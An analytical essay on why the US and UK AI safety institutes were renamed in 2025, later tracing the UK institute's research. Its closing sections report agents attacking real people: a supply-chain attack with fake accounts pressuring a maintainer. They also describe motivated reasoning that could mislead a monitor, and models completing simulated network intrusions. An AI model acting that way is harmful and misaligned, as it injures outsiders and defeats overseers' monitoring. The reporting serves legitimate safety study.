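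The administration also asked for something that looks like safety in the engineers' sense. It wanted NIST and the centre to help prepare incident response teams that would keep damage to critical services small "if systems fail". The White House did not limit this task to attacks, and systems can fail without an attacker, so the remit still included accidental harm after the word "safety" was dropped. In practice, the teams may deal mostly with hackers, because the White House listed the task under infrastructure and the associated playbooks are for cybersecurity.

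The plan also complicates Lutnick's remarks about regulation, because in it the White House suggested that regulators should, over time, explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. Steptoe points out that the centre's findings could therefore prompt rules that the centre has no power to make itself.

### Continuity or reversal?

Supporters of the announcement tended to focus on the task list, and critics on Lutnick's quotation. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that lobbies on AI policy, called the change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". In the group's press release, MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Carson credited support from both parties and praised the focus on vulnerabilities, model evaluation and the risks of domestic and foreign models. He was right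 about the testing but did not mention the new duty to fight foreign regulation. His group wanted Congress to fund the centre, so it had a reason to present the change as uncontroversial.

NIST described the change in similar terms a week after the announcement. Its acting director, Craig Burkhardt, presented it to an advisory committee on a single slide (Burkhardt's *NIST Announcements*), which covered the centre's role as industry's point of contact and its place within NIST but left out adversaries, competition and foreign rules. The trade publication MeriTalk went further and reported that Lutnick had indicated the rebrand "won't abandon safety concerns", but his statement contains no such assurance. He promised only security, and critics were worried about the distinction between security and safety.

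Paulo Carvão, a former IBM executive and a senior fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, had mixed views at first. In *From safety to secure innovation*, published the day after the announcement, he called Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory" but said the centre kept some of the institute's core objectives, and he welcomed its work on standards. He thought "safety" could cover AI's effects on society in a way that "security" does not, and ended by asking whether security would be enough.

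A month later he was much more critical. In *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) described a shift from AI governance concerned with long-term risk and public accountability to governance that put innovation, speed and competitiveness "above all". They linked the change to OpenAI, which in March had asked the government to reimagine the institute as a "single, efficient 'front door'" for AI companies. This resembles Lutnick's point of contact, but Biden had created much the same role five months before OpenAI's proposal. OpenAI more plausibly influenced the new work on competition, because the company had asked for a body that served economic competitiveness as well as national security.

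Carvão and his co-authors also analysed the 10,068 public comments on the forthcoming AI Action Plan. They found that 41% of submissions from large technology companies supported faster development with few restraints, while close to 94% of those from civil society put the public interest, responsible AI and safety first. The administration's general policy was thus out of step with many of the people who wrote in. The comments are little help in judging the centre, because they came in before its remit was rewritten, and the July article does not go through the six tasks. Its case for a reversal is convincing on Lutnick's rhetoric and the centre's foreign role, but much weaker on the testing of American models.

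Serena Oduro, a policy manager at the research institute Data & Society, objected in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (2025) that the centre would serve industry, whereas the institute had promised to work with academics and civil society as well. She also objected that the centre's stance abroad put the international network in doubt. She recalled a workshop that NIST held in November 2023 to start setting up the institute, where officials proposed a working group on "Society and Technology". She asked them to address bias and discrimination in all the groups. They did not, and the proposed group became one on "Safety & Security". If her account is right, the American body was already moving away from social harms in its first months, under President Biden, whose executive order had named them.

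NIST did not drop bias completely after 2025 either. About a year after Lutnick's announcement, it took "safety" out of the name of the institute's companion consortium. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that one of the consortium's six new task groups was to work on the bias and limitations of generative tools. The consortium is a forum for outside organisations, so this is a smaller commitment than testing by the centre's own staff would be.

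Carson and Carvão disagreed about what Lutnick had done, but both wanted Congress to strengthen the centre. Carson asked lawmakers to give it enough resources and authority, and Carvão asked for permanent funding and a mission written into law. A bill to establish the centre in law did not pass the House science committee until June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

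## How much of the change came from politics?

On the realignment reading, the institutes lost the word "safety" because new people had come to power, or because those already in power now wanted other things from AI. *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), a commentary on the international law blog Opinio Juris, says that the British government turned away from its long commitment to AI safety in 2025, "aligning with the US’s new priorities". It is easy to show that political priorities changed in Washington, and fairly easy to show the same for London, but the evidence that Washington's change caused London's is mostly timing.

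### January to March 2025

In their 2024 platform, the Republicans promised to repeal Biden's AI order because, they said, it imposed "radical left-wing ideas" on the technology. They promised to support AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing" instead (quoted in The National, 2026).

Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which opens with complaints about diversity programmes and the border. He confirmed the repeal to Congress that March in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). On 23 January he signed a new AI order, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The Benton Institute reproduces its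 policy clause, which lists the purposes of American dominance in AI as "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". The phrase "human flourishing" comes directly from the platform. Neither order abolished the US institute.

The British government was concentrating on growth. On 13 January it had published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Kyle later told Parliament would create "one of the biggest clusters of AI innovation in the world". In *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*, Jennings-Trace repeats TechCrunch's finding that a government plan from that month never used the words "harm", "safety" or "threat". A word count would not prove much, and it is unclear which document TechCrunch searched, because Jennings-Trace calls it the Plan for Change, which is the name of the government's wider programme.

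In February political leaders met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, a successor to the Bletchley Park meeting. JD Vance, the US vice-president, said in a speech there on 11 February that he had not come to discuss AI safety but "to talk about AI opportunity" (Reuters). He also warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry, a warning that the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) interpreted as aimed at the Europeans. According to *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025), he criticised "hand-wringing about safety" and made avoiding "ideological bias" one of his four main points. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit's declaration, which favoured an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI, according to Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts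 say*. Kyle announced the British institute's new name three days after Vance's speech.

The American institute seemed in much greater danger at this point. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced in early February that she was leaving. On 19 February, two news organisations reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff, according to Meyer (2025) in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*. Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* later put the planned number at 497 and reported that the administration had kept the institute's staff away from the Paris summit.

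These threatened cuts are weaker evidence of hostility to AI safety than they look, because an official who wanted only to save money could have done the institute the same damage. The plan was to dismiss people on probation, which in American agencies usually means people in their first year. The institute was new, so most of its staff were on probation. The planned cuts also covered 57% of the staff who handled incentives under the CHIPS programme, which subsidises American chip factories and has little to do with AI safety.

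A change in NIST's contracts is better evidence, because someone had to choose the wording. In early March, NIST sent members of the institute's consortium a revised cooperative research and development agreement, the contract under which outside organisations work with a federal laboratory. According to Biometric Update, the old agreement strongly encouraged technical work on discriminatory behaviour in AI models, particularly relating to gender, race, age and economic inequality. In the new one, NIST told its partners to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives.

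Biometric Update does not reproduce the agreement, so its exact wording is uncertain. But *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) also reported in April that Trump's directive on "ideological bias" had begun to reach government scientists and their partners. If both are right, NIST removed "safety" from its partners' objectives three months before Lutnick removed it from the institute's name. But there was probably no general ban on the word, since officials' draft of the new name still included it in late May.

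NIST was later quite open about the political origin of such changes. When it renamed the consortium in May 2026, it cited Trump's order of 23 January 2025 and the AI Action Plan as reasons for the group's new direction.

### The dispute over bias

The strongest evidence for the realignment reading is the treatment of bias, because it is hard to find a technical reason for dropping the subject. The British institute had measured bias itself in its 2023 experiment on career advice, before its plans shifted to other societal questions. In the US, NIST had mainly hoped its partners would do this work, under the agreements it rewrote in March. Kraus regards the British exclusion of bias as a retreat from a 2023 pledge to study bias and misinformation.

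Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, made the fullest objection. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* prints his statement. Birtwistle accepted that governments must address national security risks, and he praised quick action on criminal misuse. But he was concerned that ministers had "explicitly cut out" any attention to bias after promising that the institute would deal with a range of social harms. He also wanted somebody to study AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. According to LBC, he pointed to harm that had already happened in scandals over biased AI in Australia and the Netherlands.

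Birtwistle cited the International AI Safety Report's finding that AI systems can amplify social and political biases and so cause concrete harm. Kyle had cited the same report on loss of control, so it cannot explain why he kept that subject and excluded bias. The two men also disagreed about public opinion, though neither gave any figures. Kyle said the new name matched "what most people would expect" of such an institute, while Birtwistle said the narrower focus was out of step with what the public wants.

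Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change "disappointing". UKTN (2025) reports that the charity objected to the move away from bias and transparency towards crime and national security. The loss of work on misinformation would presumably matter to a fact-checker too, although the government had not explicitly ruled out such work.

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, made a different complaint in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). It conceded that the merit of preventing bias "can be debated" but objected that the new focus left out malfunctions, such as AI systems failing while running water supplies, electricity grids or financial markets. It compared this to ignoring the safety of an aeroplane and worrying only about who the pilot is. The group was wrong that the British institute would look only at misuse, because Kyle had kept loss of control in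 its remit. But a model can also fail without deceiving anyone or resisting correction, as in the case of the missed penicillin allergy, and Kyle did not say whether the institute would study such failures.

People who wanted less attention to risk also criticised the change. Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours wider use of AI, thought ministers should have created an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using the technology. In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), she accused them of "doubling down" on narrow risks. She assumed that the institute's focus was already narrow, which is closer to Hogarth's account of its history than to Birtwistle's.

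Birtwistle had asked whether the government still had a plan for the excluded harms. Kyle answered ten days later that other DSIT programmes covered bias. The government's February press release had said that the institute "will not focus on" bias. Kyle softened this slightly, telling Parliament that the institute's work "doesn't centre on" deciding what counts as bias. Under the later wording, the institute could perhaps still do a little of this work.

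### "Ideological bias" and "bias or freedom of speech"

Trump and Kyle meant different things by "bias". Suppose a language model that screens job applications scores women lower than equally qualified men. This is bias in Kyle's sense, which he paired with discrimination, but it is not obviously ideological bias in Trump's sense. If the developer retrained the model to score them equally, some of Trump's officials might well call the correction an engineered social agenda.

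Trump made his meaning clearer in July 2025, when he signed an order that barred federal agencies from buying AI models with partisan bias. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the order defined such bias as diversity, equity and inclusion, critical race theory and "transgenderism". Trump also said he wanted AI that pursued "truth, fairness and strict impartiality", four months after NIST had reportedly told its partners to remove "AI fairness". Brookings published a comment that the policy itself sounded like top-down censorship. The administration was asking people to look for a certain kind of bias, while Kyle was telling his scientists to stay out of the subject because, as he said in Munich, they "are not politicians – nor should they be".

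The phrase "freedom of speech" is probably the best sign of American influence in the British announcement, although British politicians have their own arguments about speech online. The phrase was in the Republican platform but not in the British institute's founding paper. According to Reuters, protecting free speech was also among the policies Vance set out in Paris, three days before Kyle used the phrase.

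Kyle may have wanted to protect the institute from those arguments without taking a side. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, told Axios he was worried that people would come to see AI safety as censorship, as had already happened with social media moderation. Senator Ted Cruz made roughly that accusation in April 2025, when, as Kraus reports, he said an AI policy non-profit was promoting standards in line with "Biden-era censorship around race and gender". If Kyle expected such accusations, he might have ruled out work on speech that his institute had never planned to do, which would explain an otherwise puzzling exclusion. His reason would still be political, but it would not depend on agreeing with Vance.

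NIST has since used the word "bias" in another way. One of the consortium's 2026 task groups is called Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, but the problems NIST lists for it are misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and susceptibility to attack, with no mention of discrimination. The group is therefore weaker evidence of continuing work on social bias than its name suggests. NIST runs it with IARPA, a research agency that serves the US intelligence community, and aims to let analysts use language models with confidence. The inclusion of misinformation is slightly odd, given the White House's instruction to delete the word from NIST's guidance on AI risk.

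### Washington, growth or the models themselves?

The political explanation is strong for the United States. The Republican Party promised a new approach before the election, the president ordered it, and NIST cited the order when it redirected the consortium. Britain's change has at least three possible causes that fit the timing: pressure from Washington, the government's own growth policy, and a real increase in what dangerous users could do with AI.

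Kraus considers the Trump administration the main cause of a wider retreat from AI safety among democracies. He suggests that foreign leaders who wanted to calm relations with Trump, at a time of tariffs and threats to alliances, may have hesitated to promote AI policies that differed from his. Britain's choices in February fit this explanation. Within a few days it joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris declaration, removed "safety" from its institute's name and praised American companies for their attention to security.

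Kyle's actions don't fit well with a wish to please Vance. Vance had emphasized "opportunity", not the "security" that Kyle put in the institute's new name. Kyle also warned about loss of control in Munich, three days after Vance had mocked people who worry about safety. He had no American name to copy, because Lutnick did not rename the US institute until June. In February the Center for AI Policy was wondering whether American policymakers would copy the British. Kyle's public statements mention no request from Washington, but they probably wouldn't mention one even if it had been made.

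The refusal to sign the declaration in Paris is also ambiguous. The British government said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. If that explanation was sincere, Britain and the United States refused for quite different reasons, since Vance objected to too much caution. The explanation would also fit the British government's decision soon afterward to put "security" in its institute's name.

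Growth policy explains the tone of the British announcement better than its content. Ministers promised to "unleash" AI and grow the economy. They published the AI Opportunities Action Plan a week before Trump took office, so his executive orders cannot have caused it, although ministers had known since November that he had won. Growth had been a motive since the taskforce of 2023, so it cannot by itself explain why the name changed in 2025. It also does not explain the choice of "security", since Bhatti's "Solutions" would have suited a growth policy much better.

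Kraus himself doubts that Trump explains the whole change. His best counterexample is France, which planned the Paris summit well before the American election. The French government had proposed EU rules for general-purpose AI models, but about 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. In between, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and investors had put €105 million into Mistral, a French AI company. Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral and former minister, warned that the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act "could kill Mistral". Some European governments were therefore moving from caution to competition while Biden was still president. In June 2025 the leaders of the G7 countries issued a statement on AI that did not use the word "safety".

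Kyle said the change was a response to models becoming more dangerous. According to him, the institute had seen "a clear upward trend" over 18 months in the capabilities most relevant to national security, and in 2024 models had for the first time performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions. This is a good reason to put more effort into studying weapons and cyber-attacks, regardless of who is in power. It is not a reason to exclude bias, because better performance in chemistry does not make a model less biased. Kyle argued that deciding what counts as bias was a job for politicians, not that the institute had too few staff to study everything.

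Rising capabilities explain even less of what Lutnick did. Kyle said in Munich that there were already "glimmers" of AI agents able to act of their own accord. Lutnick nonetheless removed system autonomy from the list of risks to test for, and a government responding only to the evidence would have kept it there.

### The institutes that kept the word

Comparing other countries helps a little. Canada, Japan and South Korea had also decided to set up institutes, and all three kept "safety" in the names through 2025. Their governments could see the same models improving, so greater capabilities did not force a name change. A turn to growth did not force one either. Kraus notes that Japan passed a bill to promote AI research and use in 2025, and that some commentators considered South Korea's new AI law far friendlier to innovation than the EU's.

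Canada's institute kept its name even though Canada was more exposed to American pressure than Britain, with Trump openly discussing annexation. American pressure alone was therefore not enough to bring about a name change. But Canadian ministers may have seen less to gain from pleasing Trump, so the Canadian case doesn't rule out American influence on Britain. The British and Canadian institutes signed a memorandum of understanding after the British one changed its name, so the difference in names did not stop them from cooperating.

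In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped "safety" from its name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They may have wanted a name that the US government could accept and that did not commit everyone else to "security". Or they may have changed it because the old name had become inaccurate, since the American and British members were no longer called safety institutes. The new name is closer to Lutnick's interest in standards and measurement than to Kyle's interest in security, which is mild evidence of American influence.

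### Was "security" a way to survive?

Some people suspect that the word "security" was chosen partly to keep the institutes alive under governments that disliked "safety". Leicht's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* gives the most developed version of this idea. He uses "securitisation" to mean the movement of decisions about AI from civilian and commercial circles to the national security authorities, and he argued in March 2025 that people who predicted this were helping to bring it about. AI developers could hope for a close relationship with government that newer rivals would find hard to match, and defence companies could hope for contracts. Safety advocates could hope to win over Republicans, who had little appetite for regulating a commercial product but might want a strategic technology to be reliable. Others then adopted the same language to avoid being left out.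 Leicht illustrated this with the line "Quick, rename the safety institute!", though he admitted that he was being facetious.

The American institute's supporters defended it on national security grounds when job cuts threatened it. Jason Green-Lowe, the director of the Center for AI Policy, told Meyer that the country would lose "the eyes and ears we need" to spot nuclear and biological risks from AI. Brad Carson, who later welcomed the renaming, called the cuts "a gift to China". The Center for AI Policy had also said it would be "fine" for Washington to copy the British name, as long as the institute kept working on both misuse and technical faults.

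The institute's supporters had reason to worry even before the cuts. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* reports that, before the handover, groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of others lobbied Congress to fund the institute and make it permanent. Cruz, who was about to chair the Senate committee that oversees technology, was a vocal critic of Biden's order, and Vance had warned that too much regulation would help only established companies.

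This shows that the institute's allies used security arguments, but not that officials chose the new names for the same reason. The name Lutnick chose does not include the word "security". It fits better with what he told senators at his confirmation hearing, before the press reported the planned cuts. He praised NIST's scientists and said he wanted a "light-touch" approach to AI like the one in cybersecurity, with America setting standards "so the world heeds our standards". The word "standards" in the new name follows quite naturally from that, as does the centre's task of securing American dominance in international standards. Leicht himself doubted that the administration was especially keen to treat AI as a military matter. When Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian uses.

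The argument is harder to apply to Britain, where Kyle was promoting the institute rather than threatening it. Its staff needed access to models that mostly came from American companies, and a name that didn't annoy officials in Washington may have helped them get it. This is only a guess about motive, and Hogarth and Kyle both said the new name simply described the work.

If anyone did choose "security" for protection, Leicht's objections to securitisation suggest a possible drawback. He warned that once a government treats AI as a security matter, officials can dismiss outside experts by saying that the real evidence is secret, and that this is very hard to undo. Kyle's decision to keep some test results from the public was already a small step in that direction.

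## What has the British institute done under its new name?

When Peter Kyle renamed the institute in February 2025, he promised that its work would not change. Judging by almost two years of publications, that promise held up better than his critics expected. The institute kept testing AI for weapons and cyber-attack risks, did much more work on loss of control, and started new work on AI's effects on society. The main subject it dropped was bias, which Kyle himself had excluded.

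### The research agenda of May 2025

Less than three months after the announcement, the institute (usually abbreviated AISI) published *Our Research Agenda*, which named six areas of risk. Cyber misuse and dual-use science covered the attacks and weapons that ministers had stressed, and criminal misuse covered the work Kyle had just announced. The fourth area, autonomous systems, covered models that escalate out of control or do harm without meaningful human oversight. The last two were societal resilience and human influence, meaning manipulation, persuasion and deception by AI.

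By May 2025 the institute was starting a programme on societal resilience, a new subject for it that year. The researchers planned to track how people and businesses were using AI and to model large-scale risks, such as overreliance on AI, economic damage from changes in the labour market, and markets that become unstable when many AI agents interact. The February press release had hardly mentioned such harms.

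The list also included risks to health or security "due to unreliable outputs from AI". That would cover the hospital model that leaves an allergy out of a patient's summary, even though the Center for AI Policy had complained that the institute's new focus left out such malfunctions. However, the institute has since published far more about attackers and misbehaving models than about ordinary unreliability.

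The six areas and the risks listed under them do not include bias. The closest item is a plan to study whether AI advice on health, relationships or careers improves or harms the wellbeing of people who ask for it. The institute had also studied AI career advice in 2023, but then it tested the advice for bias against teenagers from poorer families.

The institute also planned three research programmes on remedies. The first tests safeguards against misuse. The second, called control, looks for ways to prevent damage from a model that may not share its developers' aims, for instance by having another model monitor it. The third, alignment, studies how to stop AI systems from attempting harm in the first place. Its initial goal was to ensure that systems remain honest as they pass human-level ability and approach superintelligence. That goal is surprisingly speculative, given that the institute's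 minister had just promised the public a focus on weapons, hacking and fraud.

### What has the crime team published?

The criminal misuse team was the only new unit in Kyle's announcement. It first worked with the Home Office and the police to map how criminals might use AI, and measured how readily models would help them. The institute and other departments wrote requests for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle money from an employer without being caught. Researchers reworded the requests to make a larger set, gave them to various models, and had a language model grade each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. The institute acknowledged that the test covered only text and single questions, and that it measured whether a model complied but not whether the answer would be useful to a criminal.

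The team has published little since then. By late October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's blog had three posts mainly about ordinary crime. One, from July 2025, is about tracking how AI might enable future crimes. Another, from December 2025, describes the institute's approach to AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The third, from February 2026, presents a way to measure how much text-based models can assist in three fraud and cybercrime scenarios, not just whether they comply.

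This may understate the team's work, because police and officials could be receiving unpublished results. But child sexual abuse material was the only crime for which Kyle's officials had described a specific research task, and in May 2025 the institute still called it an "emerging area" that it was exploring. On the public record, crime has remained a fairly small part of the institute's work.

### Cyber-attacks

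Cyber testing has produced the institute's best-known results. The institute published two years of these results in its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025. According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to about 50%, and in 2025 a model completed an expert-level task for the first time. The length of some cyber tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months.

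According to the same release, which also covers the other areas the institute had tested since 2023, models were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work. The institute's testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried, but they needed several hours to find a general way around a newer model's safeguards, compared with minutes for an earlier generation.

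The eight-month estimate was soon out of date. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had "substantially exceeded" both trends it had previously fitted. The institute was unsure whether this was the start of a faster trend.

The institute also tests whether models can carry out a whole attack, using simulated networks called cyber ranges. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) describes two of these, a corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack and an industrial control system that takes seven. The institute's researchers compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that each tenfold increase in the computing power used brought roughly the same further progress, with no sign of a plateau. A model that fails a test with little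 computing power may therefore pass it with more.

Mythos Preview, which was not among the seven models, became the first model to finish the 32-step attack in April 2026, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. GPT-5.5 was the second, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute concluded the gains were not limited to one model family. By May, Mythos Preview had also completed the industrial range, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

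The April result came from a range with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, the institute said the model could attack "small, weakly defended" networks once it had access to them, but it "cannot say for sure" how the model would do against well-defended ones.

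It therefore built a harder range, Zero Energy, and published the results on 1 December 2026. The range simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months on it, with help from the American security company SpecterOps and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security agency. Unlike in the earlier ranges, the designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. A model started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows systems.

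Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had expected no model released in 2026 to pass the test. GPT-6.2 Astra passed in all 12 runs. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," said Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute.

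Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* lists most of the test's many caveats. The models ran without their usual safeguards. The network had automatic protection but no security team to respond to alarms, and one standard Windows defence was off. The network was also small and used no cloud services, which makes it unlike most companies' networks. A setup error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

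According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the institute nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". A bigger budget or a human helper could indeed have improved the results, but because of the setup error, the test is weak evidence of whether the models could have got in from outside. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warns against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

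### Persuasion and other effects on society

The institute has kept studying social harms, though not the ones that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute had in mind when he feared in February 2025 that it would stop. In September 2025 it published a large study of whether chatbots inform or misinform voters who ask them for political information. In December *Science* published the institute's research, based on large-scale experiments, on what makes conversational AI persuasive. These studies concern politics and misinformation, subjects that a cautious official might have expected ministers to dislike.

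The human influence researchers mostly run laboratory studies with human participants. They look at open attempts to persuade or deceive people, one-sided emotional attachments to chatbots, and influence that people do not notice. In one study, a "detective" questions another player by text chat to work out that player's gender. The other player is told either to be honest or to deceive. People and a chatbot can each take either role, so the researchers can compare how well the chatbot lies and how well it spots lies.

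The institute justified this game partly by its relevance to loss of control, because a system that escaped oversight might need to deceive people. It also expected research on influence to help it understand cyber-attacks in which criminals trick staff. The founding paper had already treated influence as both a security matter and a societal one, which probably helped the persuasion work continue. It's easy to explain to a minister for security why the government should know whether a chatbot can change people's minds, but much harder to make a security case for knowing whether it gives poorer teenagers worse career advice.

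Other projects have little to do with security. In February 2026 the institute published a pilot study, conducted with the government's Future of Work Unit, that measured how much AI raises workers' productivity on common tasks. In March it analysed 177,000 tools made for AI agents to find out what people use agents for. It has also studied why models tend to agree with their users, and in June it released a test, in five languages, of whether AI systems say they are AI when asked. An earlier survey of over a thousand people had found that most British respondents wanted AI to disclose that it is not human.

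### Agents that exceeded their authority

The institute's work on loss of control has expanded the most. Two months after the renaming, it published a benchmark for the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. According to the institute's agenda, the benchmark has 50 tasks. In July 2025 the institute announced the Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million for outside researchers. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and was supporting 60 projects. Some of the increase came from new partners, so British taxpayers were contributing less than the full amount.

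The danger still looked fairly remote when the Trends Report came out in December 2025. The institute had seen early signs of skills linked to autonomy, but only in tightly controlled experiments. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that none of the models had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

In August 2026, the institute discovered and disclosed that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during what it called a routine cyber evaluation. In the worst case, according to The Indian Express, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. They submitted malicious code, then created fake accounts to pressure a person into approving it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

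The incident was awkward for an organisation with "security" in its name, because its own test environment had let the agents reach outsiders. A milder warning had come in April, when an agent in one of the institute's isolated test systems worked out which organisation was running it and inferred a human operator's identity. On 1 October the institute described the security changes it had made and said work remained. It ran the later Zero Energy tests without internet access.

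The institute then tried to find out why Mythos 5 had carried out the attack. Researchers gave the model a standard summary of its actions up to the attack. In some runs they let it continue, and in others they asked it whether continuing would be harmful. They also edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. They compared the model's actions with both its written reasoning and its answers to direct questions.

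Telling the model that the target was real did not reduce the rate of attacks. When researchers asked, the model agreed that the attack would harm the target, but it attacked anyway. In its written reasoning, it often justified this by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated, but it never wrongly argued that a target was real. A model that was merely confused should sometimes make both mistakes, so the one-sided errors are the best evidence for what the institute calls "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning biased towards continuing the task. Mythos 5 did this more often than Anthropic's less capable models.

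The institute acknowledged that it studied only cyber evaluations, that models may behave differently if a task looks like a test, and that a model's written reasoning cannot fully explain what caused its actions. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but acknowledged that one of its AI monitors would probably have missed it because the model's false justification made the attack look acceptable. This is a problem for control research, which often relies on such monitors.

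In September the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. According to The Indian Express, the October analysis found the same unsanctioned behaviour in Astra and other models in a range of similar scenarios, which suggests that the false justifications are not limited to Mythos 5.

Nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, so this was not misuse. Nor was it a full loss of control, since people could still stop the agents. But it was the kind of behaviour that the founding paper had raised as a concern in 2023, and the institute had now seen it happen outside a simulation.

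### The letter to the prime minister

*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), dated 29 November 2026, is the institute's strongest warning so far. In it, the institute's two directors briefed the prime minister on the growing risks. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the main points. AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and the directors thought that self-improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence the techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They concluded that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they were "highly uncertain"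 about this.

This is a forecast, so the institute's tests cannot confirm it. The institute's staff also have some stake in their subject being seen as important. However, their doubts about safety techniques are consistent with the October findings, in which a model's false reasoning could mislead the system meant to monitor it.

Burnham repeated the conclusion the next day to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, and had the institute publish the letter. In Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he calls for international agreement on four "guardrails":

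1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept from "bad actors".

Burnham hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Burnham also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, and offered the institute's expertise to companies and other governments. He asked companies to be transparent but did not announce any power to compel them, so the institute still depends on their consent, which they do not always give. AJ Bell's *UK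 PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model.

Burnham's priorities were almost the reverse of those in the February 2025 press release, which left out loss of control. He put human control first and mentioned bad actors at the end of his fourth point. He also used the term "AI safety", which his party's government had removed from the institute's name.

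### Money, staff and leadership

In October 2026 the government announced an extra £120 million for the institute, more than the £100 million ministers gave the original taskforce in 2023. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the same package included £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats. The government argued that Britain would get the economic benefits of AI only if its infrastructure, services and businesses could withstand cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats.

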